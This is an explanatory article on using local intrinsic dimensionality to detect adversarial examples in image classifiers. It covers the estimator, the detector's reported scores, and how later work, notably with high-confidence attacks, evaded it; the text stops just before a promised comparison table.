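# Local intrinsic dimensionality as a detector of adversarial examples, and how it was defeated

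## Adversarial examples and how local dimension is measured

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of data points around a given point grows with distance from it. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed using LID to recognise adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. They offered it as a way to characterise such inputs rather than as a pure defence. Within weeks, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an LID-based detector missed almost all adversarial examples that the network misclassified with high confidence, even though they had made these examples without taking the detector into account.

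### Attacks on image classifiers

An image classifier receives an image as a list of pixel values, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier labels the image with the most probable class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a small change to an image, often too small for a person to see, can change the label. An attacker may want one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack).

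The size of an adversarial change is measured as a distance between the original image and the altered one. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. It stays low when an attacker makes many tiny changes. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker under an L∞ limit may change every pixel as long as no value changes by more than the limit. That limit is called the distortion bound, ε. A common choice for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs of ten kinds of object, is ε = 0.031 in L∞, which is 8 steps on a brightness scale of 256. Shifting all 3,072 values of such an image by 0.031 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7. Attackers can usually succeed with much less. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 distance of 0.33 to reach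 a randomly chosen wrong class. They acknowledge that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

Most attacks find the change by following a gradient. Training uses the gradient of the loss, a measure of the network's error, to work out how each weight affects the loss and adjust the weights accordingly. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the effect of each pixel instead. The fast gradient method takes a single step along the gradient; its inventors designed it for speed, not to find the smallest change. The basic iterative method takes many smaller steps. Ma and colleagues use two variants of it, one that stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image and one that runs for 50 steps and so probably carries the image well past the boundary between classes. The saliency map attack changes only a few pixels, choosing at each step the two that most push the network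 toward the wrong class.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, which Ma and colleagues call "Opt", treats the whole task as an optimisation problem. For an image x and a target class t, it searches for the altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( M(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

Zₜ(x′) is the logit of the target class, and M(x′) is the highest logit among the other classes. The squared L2 distance keeps the change small. The loss ℓ falls as Zₜ(x′) rises relative to M(x′), and stops falling once Zₜ(x′) exceeds M(x′) by κ. The constant c sets the weight of the loss relative to the distance, and the attack chooses it by binary search. If c is too small, the image keeps its old label, and if c is too large, the image changes more than necessary. The loss uses logits because the softmax probabilities vary over several orders of magnitude during the search, so no single c would work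 throughout.

The parameter κ sets the confidence of the attack. With κ = 0, the search settles on an image just across the decision boundary, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that a slight further change may restore the original label. With κ = 10, the target class must lead the runner-up by 10 logits, which makes it about 22,000 times as probable because the softmax exponentiates the logits. This larger margin requires a larger distortion of the image.

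### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and its defence in full. Under Athalye and colleagues' definition, the attacker doesn't know only the outcomes of random draws that the defence makes while running. An oblivious attack is much weaker, because the attacker works on the undefended model and ignores any detector. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence after that defence has been fully specified.

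In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts adversarial examples on one model and uses them on another. This often works, even between networks with different training data, and it works better when the first model misclassifies the examples with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, trained two copies of a detector on separate halves of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and attacked one copy with examples made against the other. Low-confidence examples evaded detection 84% of the time, and raising the confidence increased this to 98%, with 28% more distortion.

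An oblivious attack is the easiest test of a detector, and Carlini and Wagner note that a detector that fails it will also fail the harder ones. Passing an adaptive attack is more difficult to interpret, because the attack may have been poor. For example, one detector in their survey repeatedly switched off random parts of the network and flagged an input if the predictions varied too much. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from their first adaptive attack, because gradient descent could not handle the way their loss function's values changed. With a different loss, they fooled the detector 98% of the time, although on CIFAR-10 they needed about five times the usual distortion.

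### From correcting errors to detecting them

Early defences aimed to make the network label adversarial examples correctly. Defensive distillation, among the most promising, trained a second network on the probabilities output by a first network with the same architecture. Its designers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attacks succeeded against it on every image. By 2017, according to Carlini and Wagner, no defence had classified adversarial examples correctly, and researchers turned to the more modest aim of detecting them. They kept the original classifier and added a detector, a second classifier that labels each input as adversarial or benign, so that the system can reject inputs labelled adversarial.

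A detector can flag an adversarial example without working out its correct label, but only if adversarial examples differ measurably from ordinary inputs. Carlini and Wagner challenged the assumption that they do in 2017. They bypassed all ten detectors they examined and concluded that no known intrinsic property distinguished adversarial examples from ordinary inputs. LID was a new candidate for such a property.

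A detector gives each input a score and flags those that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under that curve (AUC) summarizes the detector's performance in one number. The AUC equals the probability that a random adversarial example scores above a random benign input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

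A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless. Suppose every adversarial example scores higher than 95% of benign inputs and lower than the other 5%. The AUC is then 95%, but the detector catches nothing at a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms at 1%. Carlini and Wagner therefore asked researchers to report detection and false alarm rates together, and at a minimum the detection rate at 1% false alarms. One detector they tested caught 81% of adversarial examples but also flagged 28% of benign images. If one input in a thousand were adversarial, it would raise about 345 false alarms for every adversarial example it caught.

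### Dimension from distances

The idea behind LID is that dimension shows in how fast space opens up around a point. Double the radius of an interval on a line and its length doubles; double the radius of a disc and its area grows fourfold; for a ball the factor is eight. In general the volume of an m-dimensional ball grows as rᵐ. Anyone who knows the volumes V₁ and V₂ of two balls around the same centre, with radii r₁ and r₂, can therefore recover the dimension:

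m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁).

Data have no volume, but they can be counted. Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of the point x, and put F in the place of V. Now compare the radius r with the slightly larger radius (1 + h)r. For small h, F grows by about h·r·F′(r), where F′ is the derivative of F, so the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is about h·r·F′(r)/F(r). The logarithm of the ratio of the radii is about h. Dividing one by the other and letting h shrink to zero leaves

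LID(r) = r·F′(r) / F(r).

The local intrinsic dimensionality at x is the limit of this quantity as r tends to 0. Michael Houle, a co-author of the 2018 detection paper, introduced the definition. If F(r) is proportional to rᵐ, then LID(r) is m at every radius. If the data spread evenly over a smooth surface inside a larger space, the limit is the dimension of that surface. For real data, the value is usually not a whole number.

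The formula uses only distances, not the number of coordinates. Chelly, Houle and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, illustrate this with three sets of points in a flat plane, where the number of points within distance r of the centre grows in proportion to r, r² and r⁴ respectively. Each set starts with about 120 points inside a circle. Widening the circle by 40% should bring the counts to about 170, 235 and 460, and the dimensions come out as 1, 2 and 4. They also show that the same formula measures how poorly distance distinguishes near points from slightly farther ones, because where LID is high, a small increase in radius takes in many new points.

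LID can distinguish points that have the same measured density. Ma and colleagues constructed an illustration in which an adversarial point and a normal one each had 50 close neighbours, the same average distance to them (0.19) and the same value on a standard density measure (0.92). The estimated LID was about 4.36 for the adversarial point and 1.53 for the normal one. Because the example was constructed, it shows only that LID can differ when density does not.

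### Estimating it from neighbours

Nobody knows F in practice. What one has is a sample of data points and the distances r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₖ from x to its k nearest neighbours in that sample. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, start from a result of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the tails of distributions: under mild conditions, the distances inside a small enough radius w follow a power law, F(r) = (r/w)ᵐ. The unknown exponent m is the LID. One can then ask which m makes the observed distances most likely. Apart from terms without m, the log-likelihood is

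k·ln m + (m − 1)·Σ ln(rᵢ/w).

Setting its derivative with respect to m to zero gives k/m + Σ ln(rᵢ/w) = 0. Solving for m, with the distance to the furthest neighbour, rₖ, as the radius w, yields the LID estimate:

m̂ = −( (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ/rₖ) )⁻¹.

The estimator divides each neighbour's distance by the largest one, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the negative inverse of the average. Amsaleg and colleagues identify this as the Hill estimator, which statisticians already used for power-law tails. Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel had used maximum likelihood to estimate dimension in 2004, modelling the number of points in a growing ball as a random process whose rate depends on the ball's volume. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) counts their method among the most influential in the field.

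As an invented example, let x and four neighbours lie on a line, with the neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 from x. The logarithms of the ratios of these distances to the largest are −2.30, −1.20, −0.51 and 0. Their average is −1.00, so the estimate is about 1.0, the correct dimension for a line.

If x now moves 0.5 off the line at a right angle and its neighbours stay where they are, the distances become, by Pythagoras, about 0.51, 0.58, 0.78 and 1.12. The logarithms become −0.79, −0.65, −0.36 and 0, their average is −0.45, and the estimate rises to about 2.2. It rises because the distances are now more alike. The sideways step adds the same amount to every squared distance, which lengthens the shortest distances most.

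Moving x off the line by 2 instead of 0.5 raises the estimate to about 14, although the point and the line still fit in a plane. A high estimate can therefore mean simply that a point stands well apart from its neighbours, rather than that the data extend in many directions. The estimate grows without limit as the distances to the neighbours approach equality, and it is undefined when they are all equal. An input with well-spread neighbour distances gets a low estimate, whatever label the network gives it.

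The estimate is also noisy. Its standard error, by the formula of Amsaleg and colleagues, is roughly the true value divided by √k, or 10% of the true value for 100 neighbours and 22% for 20. In their experiments, the estimates stabilised at around 100 distances. Using more neighbours reduces the noise but includes points further from x, where the power law may no longer hold. Only a larger data set eases both problems.

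On real data, Amsaleg and colleagues found LID estimates far below the number of coordinates. MNIST images have 784 pixels, but their estimates, each computed from 1,000 neighbours, averaged about 6.3, with a standard deviation of 2.7. For a collection of image descriptors with 128 coordinates, the average was 12.3. They looked more closely at a few points with very high estimates and found that these were "in some sense outliers". They suggested that a search system could discard items with unusually high estimates as noise.

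## How the LID detector works and what it scored

Ma and colleagues expected a small adversarial change to move an image out of the region that ordinary data occupy and into one with a higher LID. In their talk on the paper, they called this idea "dimensional escape."

### Why an adversarial example might have a high LID

Natural images fill very little of the space of possible images, and are usually thought to lie near curved surfaces with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An ordinary image's neighbours lie on the same surface as the image, so its LID is roughly the dimension of that surface. An attacker who can change every pixel has no reason to move along the surface, so the altered image probably ends up slightly off it. Its neighbours then come from both the original surface and others, since an image surrounded only by its old neighbours would probably have kept its old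 label. Together, these neighbours should extend in more directions than any one surface does, which should raise the LID estimate. Density could miss this change, as it does for the constructed pair of points with equal density but very different LID estimates.

Several steps here are heuristic. For a start, the definition of LID doesn't strictly apply to a point off the surface. No data lie within a small enough radius of it, so F(r) is 0 and r·F′(r)/F(r) has no value. One can only ask for the LID at a radius large enough to reach the data. Suppose the point stands at distance d from a flat m-dimensional surface over which the data spread evenly. By Pythagoras, the part of the surface within distance r of the point is a ball of radius √(r² − d²). F(r) is then proportional to (r² − d²)^(m/2), which gives

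LID(r) = m / (1 − (d/r)²).

The LID is 33% higher than on the surface if d is half of r, but only 1% higher if d is a tenth of r. The increase depends on how far the attack moves the image compared with the distance to its neighbours, and in pixel space that ratio is very small. The Carlini-Wagner attack changed CIFAR-10 images by an average L2 distance of 0.37, while two photographs whose pixel values differ by 0.1 on average are at least 5.5 apart. At a radius of 5.5, even a change pointing straight off the surface would raise the LID by less than half a percent.

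The LID estimate doesn't necessarily rise when a point's neighbours come from several surfaces, because the estimator uses only distances. The estimate rises if the groups of neighbours are about equally far away, and it can fall if one group is much closer than the others.

An adversarial example also doesn't have to leave the data surface. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, 2024) distinguishes attacks along the surface from attacks off it. For a simple class of two-layer networks, it proves that the gap between the dimension of the data and the number of input coordinates makes a network more vulnerable to changes that lead off the surface. This partly supports the first half of the argument, that attacks tend to leave the surface, but it doesn't establish that LID estimates rise when they do.

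Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* that data with a higher LID are easier to attack, a theorem that is easy to confuse with this hypothesis. It applies to the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training point. Where LID is high, near and distant neighbours are almost equally far away, so a small change to the input can reorder them. If the distances follow a power law with exponent m, the nearest of k neighbours is typically about k^(−1/m) times as far away as the kth. With 100 neighbours in 2 dimensions, the farthest is about ten times as far away as the nearest, so an attacker must reduce the farthest neighbour's distance by 90% to make it the nearest. In 20 dimensions, a 21% reduction is enough.

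The theorem is about the LID of the data before an attack. Ma and colleagues predicted that the attack itself raises the LID. That prediction could be false even though the theorem is true. They offered their account as an initial intuition that complements the theorem.

### From an image to a list of estimates

The detector works on top of a network that already classifies images. Its training data comes from images that the network labels correctly, divided at random into minibatches of 100. Each image gets two altered copies. One is an adversarial example made with a chosen attack, and the other has random noise of about the same average L2 size as the adversarial change. For the saliency map attack, which changes only a few pixels, the noisy copy instead has the same number of pixels, chosen at random, set to an extreme value. The noisy copies count as benign, so the detector can't succeed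 just by recognising that an image has been altered.

The network then processes all three versions of each image, and every layer outputs activations, the numbers it passes to the next layer. At each layer, the detector measures the Euclidean distance from each version's activations to those of only the normal images in the minibatch, and computes an LID estimate from the k smallest distances. Ma and colleagues used k = 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and k = 30 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They chose these values by cross-validation on the training images, taking the k with the highest AUC averaged over all the attacks.

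Each version of an image thus becomes a list of estimates, one per layer. The CIFAR-10 network yields 26 estimates, because the input and steps such as pooling count as layers. Logistic regression then computes a weighted sum of the estimates and converts it into a probability that the input is adversarial. It learns the weights from normal and noisy versions labelled negative and adversarial versions labelled positive. A weight can be negative, so an unusually low estimate at some layer can also suggest an attack.

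The released code, Ma's *Code for paper "Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality"* (2018), discards the smallest distance before computing each estimate, a step the paper doesn't describe. The discarded value is a normal image's zero distance to itself or, usually, an altered copy's distance to the clean original, if the two are still close. This matters because the original is in the minibatch during these tests, but someone running the detector on a stranger's image wouldn't have it.

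Ma and colleagues acknowledged that the estimator is unstable on minibatches as small as 100, but argued that the learning stage more than compensates. They found that minibatches of 1,000 raised the best AUC further. Small minibatches also make the neighbourhoods less local. A hundred images from ten classes include about ten of each, so the 20 nearest neighbours of a normal image must include images from other classes. Having neighbours on several surfaces is therefore not unique to adversarial examples here.

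### Scores against five attacks

Ma and colleagues trained one network per data set, with accuracies of 99.29% on MNIST, 84.56% on CIFAR-10 and 92.18% on SVHN. They discarded the test images the network got wrong, trained the detector on 80% of the rest and tested it on the other 20%. On CIFAR-10 that left about 1,700 images for testing, each in normal, noisy and adversarial versions.

For comparison they used two measures that Reuben Feinman and colleagues had proposed in 2017. Kernel density measures how close an input's activations in the last hidden layer are to those of training images from the class that the network assigned to it:

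KD(x) = (1/|X_c|) · Σ exp( −‖a(x) − a(s)‖² / σ² ).

The sum runs over the training images s in the assigned class X_c, a(x) stands for the activations, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly an image's contribution fades with distance. A low density suggests that the input doesn't belong in its class. The other measure, Bayesian uncertainty, is how much the predictions vary across 50 runs of the network with random units switched off. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed both in 2017, so outscoring these measures showed progress against attacks that weren't designed to evade detection, but little about attacks that were.

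The table gives the AUC, in percent, for LID and then for density and uncertainty combined. In every case, the detector was trained and tested on the same attack.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 96.89 / 82.43 | 82.38 / 70.40 | 97.61 / 86.86 |
| Iterative, stops at misclassification | 99.60 / 99.20 | 82.51 / 81.33 | 87.55 / 83.63 |
| Iterative, 50 steps | 99.83 / 98.81 | 99.78 / 98.90 | 99.72 / 99.52 |
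| Saliency map | 92.24 / 90.12 | 95.87 / 88.91 | 95.07 / 93.19 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.24 / 95.35 | 98.94 / 93.77 | 97.60 / 90.66 |

LID had the highest AUC in all fifteen comparisons. Its lead ranged from 0.2 to 14.5 percentage points, so Ma and colleagues were too generous in describing the margins as large throughout. The most impressive result was against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the strongest known at the time, where LID led by about 4 to 7 points. However, AUC doesn't measure how many adversarial examples the detector would catch at a false alarm rate of 1%.

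The two scores of about 82% on CIFAR-10 are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Fast gradient images had an average L2 change of 2.74, more than seven times that of the Carlini-Wagner images, but the detector separated them from benign inputs much less well. If the LID estimate simply reflected how far an image had moved off the data surface, the fast gradient images would be expected to be easier to detect.

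### The signal sits in the last layers

Ma and colleagues also computed the AUC for each layer of the CIFAR-10 network, using the Carlini-Wagner attack. The input and the 17 convolution and pooling layers after it were not useful for detecting adversarial examples. These examples became distinguishable in the fully connected layers near the end and stood out clearly only in the final softmax layer, which outputs the class probabilities. In that layer, in a sample of 100 images, the adversarial versions had much higher LID estimates than the normal ones, while the noisy versions had almost the same estimates as the normal ones.

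An idealised example shows how this could happen. A minibatch has ten images from each of ten classes, and the network is nearly certain of every label. Each image's softmax output is then close to a corner, the point where its own class has probability 1 and the others 0. Any two corners are √2, or about 1.41, apart. If a normal image's nine neighbours from its own class are 0.01 away and the other eleven of its 20 neighbours are 1.41 away, its LID estimate is 0.45. A noisy copy that keeps its label stays close to the same corner and gets about the same estimate.

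An adversarial example may get a probability of one half for each of two classes. Leaving out its clean original, the 19 other images of those classes are then all about 0.71 away, and the twentieth neighbour, from a third class, is 1.22 away. The estimate is 1.9, about four times as high. It is high because the image lies between two classes, about equally far from both, whether or not the image left a surface in pixel space.

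The same reasoning may explain the uneven scores. A Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 stops almost exactly at the boundary between classes, but the early-stopping iterative attack can overshoot it. In Ma's code, each step changes every CIFAR-10 pixel value by 0.005, so a single step can cover an L2 distance of 0.28, more than half of the attack's average total change of 0.48. Many of its images may therefore end up far enough inside the wrong class to resemble normal ones.

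Images from the 50-step attack probably go much further, and the detector caught those almost perfectly. These images may be unusual in another way, by being too extreme for their new class, since kernel density alone scored 98.70% on them. This explanation is a guess, because Ma and colleagues didn't break the scores down by the network's confidence. They suggested that the last layers may be more sensitive to adversarial changes, and wrote that a full understanding would have to include how the network's own transformations affect LID.

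### Training on one attack, testing on others

Because a defender rarely knows which attack to expect, Ma and colleagues trained a detector on CIFAR-10 examples made with the fast gradient method, the simplest of the five attacks, and tested it on the other four. Its AUC was 82.30% for the early-stopping iterative attack, 91.61% for the 50-step version, 89.93% for the saliency map attack and 93.32% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. They took this as a sign that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties.

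The detector lost accuracy compared with training on the same attack it was tested on, about 6 points for Carlini-Wagner and 8 for the 50-step attack. Its lead over the older measures also shrank. Against Carlini-Wagner, kernel density trained in the same way reached 91.22% and Bayesian uncertainty 91.27%. The test covered one data set and one training attack, and Ma and colleagues called it preliminary.

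Bayesian uncertainty had an AUC of only 2.65% on the 50-step attack. A score this far below 50% means that the detector almost always rated normal images as more likely to be adversarial than the attacked ones. It had learned from fast gradient examples that adversarial inputs make the network's predictions unstable. But the 50-step attack pushes an image so far into the wrong class that switching off random units barely changes the prediction, which made predictions on attacked images even more stable than on normal ones. LID's ranking didn't reverse in this way, but the result shows that a detector trained on one strength of attack can learn a rule that is reversed for a stronger one.

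Attack strength was also the main setting that the original LID experiments held fixed, with the confidence parameter κ set to 0 for the Carlini-Wagner attack in Ma's code. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) pointed out that the existing analysis had not tested adversarial examples at different confidence levels or examples crafted on a different network. In their later talk, Ma and colleagues added scores for CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations inside the network. With this step, the AUC against the Carlini-Wagner attack was 98.75% at κ = 0 and 98.45% at κ = 40.

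## How the detector was defeated

Ma and colleagues first tested the detector on attacks that were not designed to evade it, then tried to evade it themselves. They adapted a method that Carlini and Wagner had used in 2017 against the kernel density detector. The method adds a second penalty to the objective of the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the attack searches for an image that is close to the original, gets the wrong label and is classified as normal by the detector.

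### The authors' adaptive attack

The attack searches for the altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + α · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ_LID(x′) ).

The squared distance and the loss ℓ come from the ordinary attack. The new loss ℓ_LID falls as the LID estimate of x′ falls, because earlier adversarial examples had higher estimates than normal images. A binary search between 0.001 and 1,000,000 sets the constant α, which weighs the two losses against the distance. The attack computes the LID estimate only in the layer just before the softmax.

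Ma and colleagues ran this attack on 1,000 normal images, against two versions of the detector. One version used only the LID estimate from the layer that the attack targeted, and the attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images. The other used the estimates from all layers, as in the main experiments, and the attack failed on every image in all three data sets. Ma and colleagues concluded that targeting LID did not make detection more difficult.

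They contrasted this with the kernel density detector, which Carlini and Wagner had evaded on MNIST using a similar penalty. Evading it raised the average L2 change from 2.05 to 3.81.

The two tests differed in ways that favoured the LID detector. The attack's LID penalty covered only one layer even when the detector used all of them, so on CIFAR-10 it left out 25 of the 26 estimates. Carlini and Wagner had searched in two stages. They first found an ordinary adversarial example and then modified it to look normal to the detector, which let them weight the two tasks differently. Ma and colleagues describe a single search with one constant for both losses.

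### Why the search got stuck

Athalye and colleagues took the Carlini-Wagner attack's 100% failure rate as a warning sign that its search had got stuck. The attack has no limit on distortion, so in principle it could turn a picture of a cat into a real photograph of a truck. The network would probably label that photograph a truck, and the detector passes about 98% of clean images. An image that evades the detector therefore exists for practically every starting image. A detector that was hard to evade would force the attacker to make larger changes, as kernel density did on MNIST, but it would not stop an unlimited attack.

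They traced the problem to the nearest neighbours. Each distance in the LID estimate changes smoothly as the image changes, so the attack can compute a gradient for the current k nearest neighbours. But those neighbours change as the image moves. When one replaces another, the two are equally far away, so the estimate stays continuous but its slope changes abruptly. The gradient contains no information about points that are not yet among the k nearest.

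The formula for the estimate shows how this can waste the attacker's effort. Turned upside down, it reads

1/m̂ = (1/k) · Σ ln(rₖ/rᵢ).

To lower the estimate m̂, the attacker has to make the farthest distance rₖ large compared with the others. With k = 20, moving the twentieth neighbour 1% farther away helps as much as bringing all nineteen others 1% closer. However, once the twentieth neighbour is farther away than the twenty-first, it is no longer one of the 20 nearest, and moving it farther has no effect.

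Worse, the gradient can point back toward the correct class. Suppose that images lie along a line. Three images of the correct class are at 0, 1 and 2, three images of a wrong class are at 7, 8 and 9, and the network assigns the wrong class to anything beyond 2.9. The detector uses k = 3. The table shows the LID estimate for an altered image at various positions.

| Position | Distances to the three nearest | LID estimate | Label |
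|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 1.4 | correct |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | wrong |
| 4 | 2, 3, 3 | 7.4 | wrong |
| 6.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 1.4 | wrong |

An attacker at position 3 has just crossed the boundary. All three neighbours are still images of the correct class, and the quickest way to lower the estimate is to move back toward them, which restores the correct label. The attacker wants to reach 6.5, where the label is wrong and the estimate is low, but the estimate rises to 7.4 on the way there. A search that takes small downhill steps won't get past that peak. The classification loss ℓ doesn't push the image past it either if the confidence κ is 0, because the loss stops falling at the boundary.

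Athalye and colleagues saw the same two outcomes when they penalised high LID in real attacks. The images either were not adversarial or were still detected. They call the general phenomenon obfuscated gradients, a property of some defences that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist.

### High-confidence examples

Athalye and colleagues dropped the LID penalty rather than trying to repair it. They attacked the classifier as if there were no detector, but required that the network misclassify the images with high confidence. They tested these images on two CIFAR-10 detectors, one from Ma and colleagues, trained on Carlini-Wagner examples, and one they trained themselves on fast gradient examples.

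With an L∞ distortion bound of ε = 0.015, the attack cut the network's accuracy to 2%. The detector classified 97% of these adversarial examples as benign, compared with 98% of unaltered test images, so it did hardly better than flagging inputs at random. If the 97% rate also holds for the misclassified images, about 95% of the attacked images were both misclassified by the network and passed by the detector.

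The summary table in the same paper gives an accuracy of 5% at ε = 0.031. Accuracy should not be higher at this larger bound, because it allows every change that the smaller one does. The table may count detected examples as correct, since 2% and 3% add up to 5%, but Athalye and colleagues don't explain the difference.

This was an oblivious attack. Carlini and Wagner had already used high-confidence examples in 2017, including against a defence that blurs each image before classifying it. Blurring corrected the labels of 80% of low-confidence examples. High-confidence examples kept their wrong labels after blurring but needed about three times the distortion. Ma and colleagues took the design of their adaptive attack from the same paper, so they had access to this stronger test when they wrote their own.

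The changes in the successful examples were not especially large either. A bound of 0.015 means the L2 change to a CIFAR-10 image is at most about 0.83, less than a third of the average change in the fast gradient images from the original experiments. This is further evidence that detection depends on more than the size of the change.

A plausible explanation is that a confident adversarial example sits deep among the points of the wrong class, where LID is ordinary again, as at position 6.5 in the invented example. When the attacker demands high confidence, the classification loss keeps pushing the image after it has crossed the boundary, which moves it past the peak in LID. The attacker then gets a low LID estimate without having to compute LID.

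The softmax layer, where the detector had its clearest signal, shows how this could work in a network. With κ = 10, the image's output lies almost exactly at the corner for the wrong class. In the earlier idealised minibatch, such an image would have ten neighbours 0.01 away and ten 1.41 away. Its LID estimate would be about 0.40, compared with 0.45 for a normal image and 1.9 for one halfway between two classes.

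Kernel density provides some indirect evidence. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with its closest adversarial example and found that the adversarial one had the higher density 80% of the time, meaning it was closer to the training images of the wrong class than the original was to those of its own class. This is a different statistic on a different network, but it shows that adversarial examples don't have to look like outliers in the class they are assigned to.

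This explanation can't be complete, because the 50-step iterative attack also carries images far past the decision boundary, and the original LID detector separated those images from benign inputs almost perfectly after training on them. High-confidence examples may therefore differ from normal images in a way that a detector could learn. Neither detector that Athalye and colleagues tested had trained on high-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples.

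### Training the detector on confident examples

Lu and colleagues used the networks that Ma and colleagues had released, attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and varied the attack's confidence, κ, from 0 to 40. For each value of κ, they trained a detector on examples made with the same attack at the same confidence. This favours the defender, who normally doesn't know what settings the attacker will choose. They also trained one detector on a mixture of all five confidence levels. The table gives their results for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, in percent.

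| κ | AUC, same confidence | Detection rate, same confidence | Detection rate, mixed confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.05 | 89.17 | 44.58 |
| 10 | 93.87 | 65.35 | 43.05 |
| 20 | 83.24 | 43.18 | 42.67 |
| 30 | 82.87 | 43.31 | 43.69 |
| 40 | 82.87 | 40.38 | 41.65 |

Even with matched training, the detector missed more than half of the adversarial examples once κ reached 20. The AUC was still about 83% at κ = 40, which understates this failure. On MNIST, the detection rate started lower, at 59% for κ = 0, fell to 31% at κ = 30 and recovered to 49% at κ = 40. Lu and colleagues did not report the false alarm rates for these detection rates, so the results can't be compared directly with the 3% that Athalye and colleagues found.

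Training on mixed confidences made the detector worse, which surprised Lu and colleagues because it had five times as many adversarial examples to learn from. At low confidence (κ = 0) the detection rate halved, while from κ = 20 upward it stayed about the same. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that the detector's logistic regression has only one set of weights. If low-confidence examples have unusually high estimates and high-confidence examples have ordinary or unusually low ones, no single set can flag both groups well.

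The detector also missed many low-confidence examples from the elastic-net attack, which generalises the Carlini-Wagner attack by adding a penalty on the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. At κ = 0 on CIFAR-10, a detector trained on elastic-net examples caught 43% or 65% of them, depending on which distance the attacker used to pick the best one. The corresponding rate for the Carlini-Wagner attack was 89%.

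Finally, Lu and colleagues crafted the examples on a different network and transferred them to the one with the detector. Detection rates fell further, to 36% on MNIST and 18% on CIFAR-10 for the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 40. The CIFAR-10 figure overstates the problem, because the network still classified 84% of the transferred images correctly, and missing those does no harm. The paper's figures imply that the detector caught about 38% of the images that did fool the network, nearly the same as the 40% without transfer. On MNIST, about 95% of the transferred images fooled the network, and the detector caught only 35% of those, down from 49% without transfer.

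### Whether LID was a defence

Ma and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues in correspondence that they had not intended their classifier as a defence. Athalye and colleagues reported this and agreed that the paper had not proposed LID as a defence as such. They tested it anyway because they expected readers to wonder whether it could serve as one, and concluded that it was inadequate.

The authors describe the paper's aim fairly, but the paper also made a claim about security. The original text listed among its contributions that the detector "is robust to the Optimization-based attack" of Carlini and Wagner, and it presented the adaptive attack under a heading about robustness. A reader could reasonably conclude that LID was hard to evade, and Athalye and colleagues refuted that conclusion.

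In a March 2018 revision, Ma and colleagues narrowed their claims. They wrote that their main goal was to characterise adversarial examples, and they limited the comparison with other detectors to the attacks considered in the paper. They described the Carlini-Wagner attack that the detector had withstood as a normal, low-confidence attack and left the effect of attack confidence to future work.

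In the slides for their conference talk, Ma and colleagues still presented the failed adaptive attack as evidence that adversarial examples with low LID are difficult to generate on purpose. But on the last slide, which responds to both critiques, they wrote that they were characterising adversarial examples "instead of proposing a perfect detection method". On the same slide they reported the new results for CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation, where the AUC hardly fell at high confidence. The detector caught 96% of Carlini-Wagner examples at κ = 40, and about one in 18 of the inputs it flagged was benign.

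Those results suggest that the weakness at high confidence depends partly on how the network was built, since Lu and colleagues had measured a detection rate of 40% at the same κ without batch normalisation. Ma added batch normalisation to the released code in September 2018. But the eight attacks on the slide were all standard, and none targeted the detector on the new networks.

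## How detectors have been tested since

Ma and colleagues presented the LID detector at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Athalye and colleagues examined it alongside eight defences from the same conference whose designers claimed, without formal proof, that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those completely and one partly. The table gives each method's accuracy under attack, with distortion bounds in L∞ unless marked.

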